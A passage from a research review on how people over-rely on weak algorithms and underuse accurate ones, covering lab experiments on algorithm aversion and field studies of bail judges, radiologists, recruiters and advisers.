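If people treated an algorithm as a partner in this way, they would over-rely on a bad one for the same reason. But this explanation has two problems. First, people may give a partner an equal say to be polite, to avoid a quarrel or to keep the other person willing to cooperate, and these reasons don't apply to software. Second, participants in the equality experiments kept nearly equal weights when they learned who was better, whereas the Osaka students cut the weight on the bad algorithm from 0.47 to 0.17 after practice. Equality bias may help to explain where people start when they know nothing about their own skill, but it doesn't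 explain why they still give a bad algorithm some weight once they know.

### Saving effort

Accepting an algorithm's answer takes less effort than thinking a problem through. People who could do better may accept the algorithm's worse answer because they never try to produce their own.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people short reasoning problems that tempt most readers into a quick but wrong answer, and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some problems correctly and others wrongly. People who could consult it did better than people without it when its answers were right, and worse when its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

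Saving effort may not be the only reason people follow a chatbot's faulty advice. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave encouraged participants to make the effort by paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback on each problem. This improved their performance, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy. The payments may have been too small to make the extra thought worthwhile. Many people may also have thought about the problem and found the chatbot's wrong answer convincing, since these problems are designed to have a wrong answer that seems right.

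These results are more about relying on wrong answers than about relying on a worse adviser. Someone who solves half of such problems alone could reasonably consult a chatbot that solves more, and would then sometimes accept a wrong answer to a problem she would have solved herself. To show that people give up overall accuracy to save effort, an experiment would need a chatbot that was less accurate than its participants, and the participants would need good reason to know this.

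Saving effort explains little of why students in the Osaka experiment relied on such an algorithm. They had already entered their own forecast for every graph before they saw the algorithm's, and in the choosing task, keeping their own number took as much effort as taking the other one. They could still avoid thinking about which number to keep, and they had little to gain from thinking about it. If the choosing task decided her bonus, relying on the bad algorithm cost a practised student only about 50 to 75 yen on average (less than a US dollar). Small stakes may have made students careless, but careless students could also have kept their own forecast every time.

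### Hedging

A person may give weight to an algorithm she thinks is worse because she isn't certain that it is. Moving her answer part of the way towards the algorithm's protects her from the worst outcome, which is ignoring the algorithm when it was right and she was wrong. In the free task, this could be a reasonable choice for someone who dislikes risk, even if it makes her slightly less accurate on average.

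Tse and colleagues tested for a similar tendency, the compromise effect, in which people pick the middle option. They reasoned that if it mattered, students would give the bad algorithm more weight in the free task, where they could compromise, than in the choosing task, where they couldn't. None of the three groups with the bad algorithm did so. In the group that had seen both sets of errors, the weight was lower in the free task (0.17, against 0.28 in the choosing task), though the difference just missed significance.

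The test is too weak to support their conclusion that the compromise effect played no part. The two tasks used different graphs, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers avoid comparing the tasks for that reason. The averages could also match by accident. A student who takes the algorithm's forecast on two graphs out of ten has an average weight of 0.2, and so does a student who moves a fifth of the way towards it on every graph. The second student might be hedging even though her average doesn't change between the tasks.

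Students in the choosing task couldn't hedge by mixing the bad algorithm's forecasts with their own, because only one graph counted for the bonus. A student who used the algorithm's forecast on two graphs and her own on eight had a one-in-five chance that her bonus would depend on the worse forecaster.

A student who sometimes takes a worse algorithm's forecast over her own may be probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it turns out to be right. Psychologists have long known that people often do this when they must guess repeatedly between two options. Suppose the student thinks, correctly, that the algorithm will be closer on a quarter of the graphs, but can't tell which. If she always keeps her own forecast, she will have the closer number 75% of the time. If she takes the algorithm's forecast on a random quarter of the graphs, she will have the closer number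 on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of them.

Given the accuracies that practised students had in the choosing task, the bad algorithm would have been closer than the student on about 30% of graphs if their errors were independent, and on fewer if their errors overlapped. This is consistent with the 20% to 28% of graphs on which students took its forecast. Nobody has tested this explanation on the Osaka data, but it would account for why students took the bad algorithm's forecast at a rate well above zero and why most groups chose the graphs no better than chance.

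### Sharing blame

People often have to justify their decisions at work. A case worker who makes a mistake by following an algorithm can point out that she followed the official recommendation, but if she overrides it and is wrong, she has to answer for the mistake alone.

This can make it sensible for her to follow an algorithm that she knows is worse. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases and the algorithm in 70%, with independent errors. When they disagree on a yes-or-no decision, she is right 63% of the time, so she should trust her own judgement if she cares only about accuracy. But suppose her manager blames her twice as much for a mistake she made by overriding the algorithm as for one she made by following it. Over 100 disagreements, overriding would lead to 37 mistakes and 74 units of blame, whereas following would lead to 63 mistakes but only 63 units of blame. Following the algorithm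 reduces her total blame whenever a mistake made by overriding it brings more than about 1.7 times as much blame as one made by following it.

If her manager instead expects her to exercise judgment, she may get more blame for following a bad recommendation without question, and she would then override the algorithm too often.

The students in the Osaka experiments had no manager or client to answer to, yet they over-relied on a bad algorithm. The experiments therefore show that people can over-rely without this motive, but not how common the motive is. Removing the imaginary employer didn't reduce their reliance, although an imaginary employer is a poor substitute for a real one who can discipline people. A proper test would use the same algorithm and cases throughout, and vary whether someone reviews the decisions and how harshly they judge a failed override. If blame matters, people should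 follow the bad algorithm more when a reviewer punishes overrides, while their private ratings of its accuracy stay the same.

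## Why people set aside an algorithm that outperforms them

The Osaka students also underused the good algorithm. Those who had practised took its forecast on only about half of the graphs, although its stated error was well below their own. The best-known explanation for such underuse is that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

### Watching a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this explanation in five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, people read the applications of real MBA students and predicted each student's performance as a class percentile. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model given the same information predicted more accurately than people in every study.

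In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the human's results, the model's, both or neither. The human was the participant, except in the fourth study, where it was someone who had taken part in the first. The results covered 15 practice cases in the MBA task and 10 in the airline task, and included the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the human's or the model's next forecasts.

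The table covers people who saw both sets of results. The last two columns compare them with people who had not seen the model's results. The falls are approximate figures derived from the paper's significance tests.

| Study | Average miss: human, model | Saw the model win | Fall in share betting on the model | Fall among those who saw it win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MBA) | 26.7, 23.1 | 61 of 90 | 40 points | 33 points |
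| 3a (airline) | 8.5, 4.3 | 92 of 99 | 13 points | 10 points |
| 3b (airline) | 8.3, 4.4 | 232 of 257 | 15 points | 12 points |
| 4 (MBA, another person) | 26.7, 23.1 | 60 of 89 | 24 points | 17 points |

People who had seen the model's results were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Of the falls in willingness, only the 10-point one could easily be due to chance. Seeing the human's mistakes, which were larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the human. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of results, and the aversion to the model appeared under three different payment rules.

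The falls were smaller in the airline task, where the model's advantage was much clearer. In the MBA task, entering 50 for every student would have given an average error of about 25 points if the students' percentiles were spread evenly. The model did only slightly better than that, and participants did slightly worse. So people who saw the model perform had good reason to think less of it, but not to prefer their own forecasts.

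Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Participants' estimates in the first study suggest that a simpler cause may also have contributed. The table shows how often they thought each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the truth.

| What people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
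|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| Actual accuracy | 18% | 14% |

People who saw the model's results lowered their estimate of it but still overrated it. They had initially expected more of the model than of themselves, so their estimate of it had more room to drop. People who saw only their own results also lowered their estimate of themselves. A person could therefore judge the model's errors and their own by the same standard and still lose more confidence in the model. To show that people judge machines more harshly, an experiment would have to make both the errors and the initial expectations equal, and these studies did neither.

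### Believing the model is better and still declining it

Some participants thought the model was better and still bet on themselves. In Study 3b, 795 of the 1,036 participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Of those 795, 37% of the people who had not seen the model's results bet on themselves anyway, as did 45% of those who had.

Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. They seem to have treated the human as the default and wanted a reason to switch. But confidence was rated on a five-point scale, so people who rated both a 3 may still have been slightly more confident in one.

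Participants gave these ratings after they chose. Some who bet on themselves may have rated the model lower to justify their choice, in which case even more people had known that the model was better. Those who bet on themselves also gave up very little money, about 20 cents on average in Study 3b and 40 cents in Study 1.

### Why feedback can make people abandon a good rule

Explicit warnings don't reliably stop people from setting aside a better rule. In the honours-roll experiment in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), the rule was to answer "honours" if at least two of the three grades on a report card were A's, and "not honours" otherwise. According to Liang and colleagues, one group read that "most people can't judge at a rate better than 70% correct" and that people who try do a lot worse. Most people still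 departed from the rule, and those who got feedback did so more.

The warning applied only to most people, so someone who thinks she is better than most can fully believe it and still ignore the rule. Liang and colleagues suggest that some participants may have taken the warning as a challenge, or trusted their own knowledge of college grades. They also suggest that people in such experiments may doubt that the researcher wants the same response every time.

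Feedback can make matters worse because the question has only two answers, so whenever the rule is wrong, the opposite answer would have been right. A person who follows a rule that is right 70% of the time will see about 30 cases in every 100 where she would have done better to depart from it, and she may be tempted to look for what they had in common. Departing from the rule helps only if she can identify a group of students for whom it is wrong more than half the time. If she departs from it in 20 of the 100 cases at random, she gets about 6 of those right instead of 14, and her overall accuracy falls from 70% to 62%.

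She will also find patterns that aren't there. Suppose she has seen three students with an A in mathematics and a C in history. Even if the rule is right 70% of the time for such students, there is a 22% chance that it was wrong about at least two of the three. If she checks ten unrelated combinations of grades, with three students each, there is about a 91% chance that at least one will look like an exception to the rule. Someone who gets no feedback has no basis for these theories because she never sees the rule fail.

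With enough cases and feedback, people should eventually discover that a pattern is false. But each time they depart from the algorithm to test a pattern, they lower their score on average, and a lucky run can keep them believing in it for a long time.

### Better aids leave more accuracy unused

People can also underuse an algorithm without rejecting it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) measured how efficiently 127 people used a diagnostic aid. Efficiency here means how close a person's accuracy comes to the best she could achieve by combining her own impression with the aid's answer. She can therefore be more accurate with the aid than without it and still use it inefficiently.

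The task was signal detection, which means deciding whether something is present when the evidence is noisy, like a faint shadow on a scan. The person gets an impression of some strength and says "yes" if it is above a threshold. If she also has an aid, she should lower the threshold when the aid says "yes" and raise it when the aid says "no". The supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, shows how far. If signals are present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule becomes

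best shift = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d

where p is the probability that the aid's answer is right. The person's own sensitivity, d, is the distance between her average impression when the signal is present and when it is absent. Both the shift and d are in standard deviations of her impressions. The threshold should move further when the aid is more reliable (a higher p) and when the task is harder (a lower d).

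The table shows how much worse a person would do if she moved her threshold by only half a standard deviation, whichever aid she had. The figures assume that the aid's errors are independent of hers and that it is equally accurate with and without a signal.

| Right on her own | Aid right | Best shift | Best possible accuracy | Accuracy with a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 60% | 0.4 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
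| 69% | 85% | 1.7 | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| 69% | 96% | 3.2 | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 85% | 3.5 | 85.0% | 71.8% |

The small shift is almost exactly right with the worst aid, but with the best one it loses her 13 percentage points, and she would do much better by repeating the aid's answer. A harder task has a similar effect (last row).

In the 2023 experiment, people with the most reliable aid and those with the hardest task fell furthest short of the best possible performance, and the loss of accuracy was substantial. The researchers conclude that people don't increase their reliance on an aid enough when it gets better or the task gets harder. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, had found the same for reliability, using aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. People used the 60% aid almost optimally, though it did not improve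 their performance, and used the more reliable ones inefficiently.

In earlier experiments by Bartlett and McCarley (2017), reported in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers compared participants' performance with seven strategies, including always following the more accurate party and tossing a coin whenever the person and the aid disagreed. Performance came closest to the two least efficient strategies.

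Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, compared three models of how people used an aid. In the best-fitting model, people deferred to the aid completely on some trials and adjusted their threshold too little on others, rather than making a small, steady shift throughout.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, another 2025 study, found in one of its two experiments that an aid improved efficiency more on difficult tasks. This seems to conflict with *Leaving money on the table*, but the two results can both be true because the first study compared people with their own unaided performance and the second compared them with the best possible performance. In the table, the person with the 85% aid gains more on the harder task but also leaves more of the possible gain unused. She gains about 10 points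 when she would have been right 69% of the time alone, and 12 points when she would have been right 60% of the time.

### Is it the machine, or any outside advice?

People also give too little weight to advice from other people. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reviews this research and lists three possible reasons. People may stay too close to their first estimate, they may be overconfident, or they may discount the adviser because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

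People who discount advice still take its quality into account. In an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), described by Pálfi and colleagues, people answering general knowledge questions could judge their adviser only from outcome feedback. They gave a poor adviser's advice an average weight of 0.26 and a good adviser's 0.52.

If general discounting is the main cause, people should underuse human and algorithmic advice about equally. Logg and colleagues found that people gave an algorithm's estimate more weight than a person's, which suggests that they have no special prejudice against machines, at least before they see one perform. In a signal-detection task, however, McCarley (2020) found that people working with a fairly accurate aid were much less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. That could reflect distrust of machines, but human partners may also have ways of sharing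 information that an aid lacks. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites a study of human pairs in which talking improved joint performance even without feedback. The same paper found that people gave good aids too little weight and poor ones too much, and that misplaced trust and confidence did not fully explain these errors.

In the fourth study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between a model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model's results turned some of them away from it. A general tendency to discount outside advice can't explain this, because both forecasts were outside advice. The share choosing the model fell by 24 points, compared with 40 in the first study, where the alternative was the participant's own forecast. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the difference would make sense if people in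 the first study were attached to their own judgment as well as losing faith in the model.

In Study 2, people who earned money for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than people with stricter payment rules. They were more confident in their own judgment (3.2 against 2.7 on a five-point scale) but no less confident in the model. The generous target apparently made the task feel easy enough to do without the model.

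### Gambling on a near-perfect answer

People may prefer a less accurate forecaster because it is occasionally exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti (2020) found that the first unit of error bothers people more than later ones. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12.

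Suppose a model's forecasts are always off by 5 crates, while the planner's are exactly right half the time and off by 12 the other half. Her average error is 6, so the model is more accurate. But if her displeasure grows with the square root of the error, she feels about 2.2 units of displeasure at each of the model's forecasts and an average of only about 1.7 at her own. She can therefore prefer her own results even if she knows the model is more accurate.

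Dietvorst and Bharti also had people choose between two models with the same average performance. People preferred the one that was more often exactly or almost exactly right, although it was also more likely to be far off. Distrust of machines can't explain this preference, since both options were models. In other experiments, people chose between their own predictions and an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. They chose themselves more often as outcomes became less predictable, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their choice depended more on whether they thought their own predictions were more likely to be perfect.

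This explanation therefore applies only to people who think they are more likely than the model to be perfect. In Study 3b most people believed the opposite, yet seeing the model perform still put some of them off using it. A preference for long shots may explain many refusals in unpredictable settings, but it can't be the only reason people abandon a model after watching it err.

### Wanting some control

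People may also refuse an algorithm because accepting it means giving up any say in the result. In the 2015 studies, choosing the model meant accepting its forecasts unchanged. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. It mattered relatively little how much they were allowed to change the forecasts. This suggests that people value having some control for its own sake, since people who wanted to correct the algorithm's mistakes should have cared about how large a change they could make.

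A wish for control may explain why people refuse to hand over a decision, but it can't be the only obstacle. Participants in the signal-detection experiments and those who had the honours-roll rule made every final decision themselves, yet they still used the advice too little. In the study with a stranger's forecasts, people had no control over either option, so a wish for control gave them no reason to prefer one over the other.

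### How well the findings hold up

The evidence that people don't make the best use of an aid is more consistent than the evidence that seeing its mistakes drives them away. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found this shortfall again in a task closer to real work. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* had people judge whether two photographs showed the same face. A face recognition system made them more accurate, but on average they were still less accurate than the system alone. People who said they trusted the system gained more from it, but also seemed to accept more of its mistakes. Still, 46% of participants did at least as well with its help as the system did alone. Some of them were probably lucky, but the lower average doesn't mean that everyone would have done better by deferring to the system.

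People don't always discount an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement. Pálfi and colleagues gave British general practitioners descriptions of hypothetical patients and estimates from a real cancer risk calculator. On average, the doctors gave the calculator's estimate the same weight as their own, and they didn't give it much less weight when it contradicted them.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a replication. They used a larger sample because some similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results, and the effect appeared again. Other teams' results are more mixed. Liang's students often kept asking for an algorithm's help after seeing it make only mistakes, and the Rock-Paper-Scissors players rejected less advice when the algorithm had done well early on. People in these experiments could decide case by case whether to use the algorithm, unlike those in the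 2015 studies. Someone who must commit to one forecaster for ten rounds may react more strongly to its mistakes. Liang's students also knew to expect mistakes, whereas the MBA participants knew only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model.

### When declining is reasonable

People can sensibly ignore an algorithm that adds little to what they can see for themselves. In the example above, someone who is right 69% of the time without help could gain at most about 1.5 percentage points from an aid that is right 60% of the time. Ignoring the aid is reasonable if reading its answers takes any effort.

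The results she has seen may also favour her. In the first MBA study, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results did not see the model win. Betting on themselves was a mistake for long-run accuracy, but they could not have learned that from the 15 cases they saw. The airline participants had a weaker excuse, because nine in ten of those who saw both sets of results saw the model win, usually by a wide margin.

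Someone who knows that an algorithm is more accurate on average can still be right to decline it, depending on what she is paid for. Suppose the wholesaler pays the planner a bonus only for forecasts within two crates. She will never earn it with the model, which always misses by five, but she will earn it half the time with her own forecasts, so she should submit her own. The wholesaler would rather have the model's, because it has to throw away unsold strawberries whether or not she gets her bonus.

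## What happens among professionals at work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or people recruited online, who did unfamiliar tasks for small sums. Professionals might use an algorithm better, because they have practised the work, often know things about a case that aren't in the algorithm's data, and have more to lose from a mistake. But they may also be more confident without being more accurate.

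### Whether overrides improve on the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm adds up points for things like age and past convictions, and recommends jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

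The judges always saw the algorithm's recommendation, so nobody knows how accurate they would have been without it. The study therefore compares the algorithm alone with judges who had its help. If the algorithm alone would have done better, a judge's overrides did more harm than good.

Judges also differ in how strict they are, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. Some of those people had been jailed, so, as before, their outcomes were unseen. But the court's shift system assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Their cases show roughly how such defendants behave when all of them are released, and the researchers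 extrapolated from nearly everyone to everyone.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Across all judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

This can happen if judges jail people who are less likely to commit misconduct than those they release. Among the 83% of defendants who went free, 15.9% committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the figure would have been 14.7% if everyone had gone free, which implies a rate of only about 9% for the jailed defendants had they been released. The 9% is very rough, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

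The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error is six points, so the true share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. The share fell to 5% when Angelova and colleagues replaced the court's simple points system with a machine learning model. Their study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main result.

Like judges, hiring managers seem to do harm when they override recommendations. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in which managers who did so more often ended up with worse hires.

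### What the better judges do differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, a law degree and a past as a prosecutor made no reliable difference to whether a judge was among the better ones. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in that group.

Both groups also used the algorithm's own inputs in much the same way. The researchers modelled each group's decisions from those inputs alone, and the two models' decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. But the better judges did better than their model, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mainly from how they used information that the algorithm ignores.

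In this court, most of that information is on paper. Judges generally decide before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes, using a report that includes the defendant's address, the details of the charge and an officer's notes on any aggravating factors. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, and less on race.

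Weaker judges also seemed to react more to hearing the case of a defendant charged with a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. In the four shifts after their first such case, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups is only borderline significant. Such a case is a vivid example of what can go wrong, but it gives a judge almost no information about other defendants.

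Most of the weaker judges' shortfall seems to come from inconsistency of this kind. Their misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and their regular habits, including how they usually treated the extra details in the report, explain only about one point of that gap. The rest comes from decisions that the researchers couldn't predict from the report. A judge with slightly wrong rules would have done less harm if she had applied them consistently.

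The "better" group may include some judges who did worse than the algorithm, because the researchers put a judge there unless they were at least 90% sure that she did worse. Still, the differences between judges weren't just luck, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

A judge would struggle to find out which group she belongs to. The average judge in the study decided about 610 cases and overrode the algorithm in about 110 of them. The researchers say that even with the whole court's data, they can't reliably tell how well any individual judge did. The judge herself sees much less, because when a defendant she released is arrested again, the new case usually goes to a colleague. So a judge who wrongly thinks she is in the top 10% will seldom see proof that she isn't.

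### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists also have information that an AI may lack. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each condition, the radiologists gave the probability that the patient had it and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. They always saw the X-ray. Depending on the case, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays in all four ways, with at least two weeks between readings.

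The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and, as the radiologists knew, never used clinical histories. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. These specialists had also read the clinical histories, which may make the histories look somewhat more useful than they are.

By this measure, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident or they were unsure, and less accurate when the AI was unsure or they were confident.

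Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. If that shadow is all the AI has to go on, its estimate adds nothing, and she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she will notice that 30% is well above the usual 10% and raise her estimate. A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how far:

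new odds = her odds × (AI's odds / usual odds)^b

Here b is the weight she gives the AI's evidence, and a probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. At full weight (b = 1), the new odds are 0.43 × (0.43 / 0.11), or about 1.65, so two estimates of 30% have combined into a probability of 62%. At half weight (b = 0.5), the probability is about 46%. Underweighting the AI makes her error smaller, but she would still have done better without the AI.

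A radiologist who only underweighted the AI's prediction would move in the right direction but not far enough, so on average any decision she changed would change for the better. Treating evidence she shares with the AI as separate can take her past the right answer, which explains how useful information can make an expert worse. The Osaka students' use of a bad algorithm was consistent with the same mistake, but the evidence here is stronger because the researchers could compare the same radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without the AI.

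Distrust doesn't seem to be the main cause. The radiologists had seen the AI's past results and its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% considered it inaccurate. But some may have thought, in some cases correctly, that they were among the 22% of radiologists who beat it.

The researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists correctly combined the prediction with their own assessment, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The experiment used old cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The AI was a 2019 model that couldn't read a doctor's notes. A newer system that could read them would leave the radiologist with less to add.

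### Better advice and less attention

Professionals may also stop looking for what the algorithm has missed. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that this becomes more likely as the algorithm improves. A recruiter has less reason to put effort into checking an AI's advice if it is usually right. In his mathematical model, a more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse final decisions.

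He tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's actual score. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, and he told them how accurate theirs was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications, eight of which came with the AI's advice, but no feedback on the remaining 32. The table covers those 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

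| AI's stated accuracy | Recruiters' decisions that were right | Decisions that matched the AI's advice | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | – | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 53% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were less accurate than those with the 75% accurate AI. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer, but still of borderline statistical significance, on a ten-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence (7.2 against 7.4).

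The difference in time is much more reliable. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on an application with the weaker AI and 19 with the better one. But recruiters without AI spent only 20 seconds, so the better AI didn't clearly make anyone less careful than usual. The weaker AI may instead have made people more careful.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time on its own, so recruiters lost about 11 percentage points of accuracy by overriding it. He also doubts that the difference between the two groups would replicate. The instructions said that one AI performed "very well" and the other "well", but they also differed in several other words, so it is unclear what recruiters reacted to.

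The table also indicates whether recruiters relied on the better AI too much or too little. There were only two options, so whenever a recruiter and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Out of 100 applications, recruiters must have rejected about 18 of the AI's 85 correct recommendations and accepted about 7 of its 15 mistakes. They may have been inattentive, but they made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

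By the same calculation, recruiters using the weaker AI would have had to catch about 24 of its 25 mistakes while rejecting 23 of its 75 correct recommendations. People who were right only 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have spotted mistakes that well, so the published figures for this group may not be fully comparable.

The clearest evidence that professionals may fail to act on what they have been told comes from the group with the nearly perfect AI. Dell'Acqua told them that its recommendations were right more than 99% of the time, and they saw how it performed on eight applications, with feedback. They still overrode it on about 15% of the remaining applications, and almost every override was a mistake.

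### What an adviser learns in conversation

College advisers talk to their students, so they can learn much more than the bail judges can about things an algorithm doesn't know. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a randomised trial at Georgia State University with 1,037 students who started in 2016. Of these, 520 got intensive advising that included an algorithm for flagging students at risk, and the rest got ordinary advising. After four years, the first group's average grade was 0.16 points higher. After six years, significantly more of them had graduated.

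Those results can't show whether the algorithm or the advisers deserve the credit. To find out whether the advisers added anything, the researchers used records of 5,269 meetings, in which five specially trained advisers noted which of 20 kinds of help they had given. They compared students who look the same in the university's data. If an adviser sends only one of two such students to a career counsellor, and her choices are related to how students later do, she may have known something that the data didn't show.

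Five kinds of help passed the test. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly targeted in this way. The advisers' written comments fit this, often mentioning money problems, personal circumstances or career plans.

But an adviser could pass the test without any insight. If she tossed a coin to decide who should see a career counsellor, and counselling improved everyone's grades, her choices would be related to later grades even though she knew nothing special about anyone. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that observational data alone can't settle the question. They also didn't have the risk scores from the time, so they couldn't test whether advisers did better when they departed from the algorithm. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions where the programme had a significant benefit.

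Advisers also do a different job from judges or radiologists. The algorithm estimates who is likely to struggle, and the advisers find out why and decide what to do about it. They can therefore add a lot even if they are much worse than the algorithm at predicting who will drop out.

### Experts who made few mistakes

Experts in a quiz competition, though not professionals, got much better results than those in the court and X-ray studies. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 24 question-answering matches in which 23 human experts worked with 16 AI agents. In 387 cases, the experts chose whether to hand a question to an AI before seeing its answer, and in 1,440 cases they saw an AI's suggestion and chose whether to adopt it.

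The human-AI teams did better than either humans or AIs alone. Experts failed to use a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.5%. The AIs' stated confidence was little help to them, because it was hardly better than chance at showing who was right when expert and AI disagreed.

One likely reason is that a good quiz answer is easier to recognise than to think of. An expert who couldn't come up with a name may see at once that it fits every clue. People who sorted blurred photographs with a classifier's help may have had the same advantage. A judge can't check a recommendation to detain a defendant this way, because nothing in the defendant's file shows whether it is right.

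The experts' rate of under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with their own wrong first answer. Lu and Yin had found that ordinary people take agreement as a sign of accuracy, and expertise evidently doesn't prevent this. The low overall error rates call for some caution, because there were only 23 experts and a match includes many questions on which the right choice is obvious.

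### What real stakes change

Judges can lose their jobs for being wrong, while the radiologists, recruiters and quiz players risked little. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

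Public pressure made judges rely on the algorithm more without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, since voters may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime but hardly ever about a harmless one who stayed in jail.

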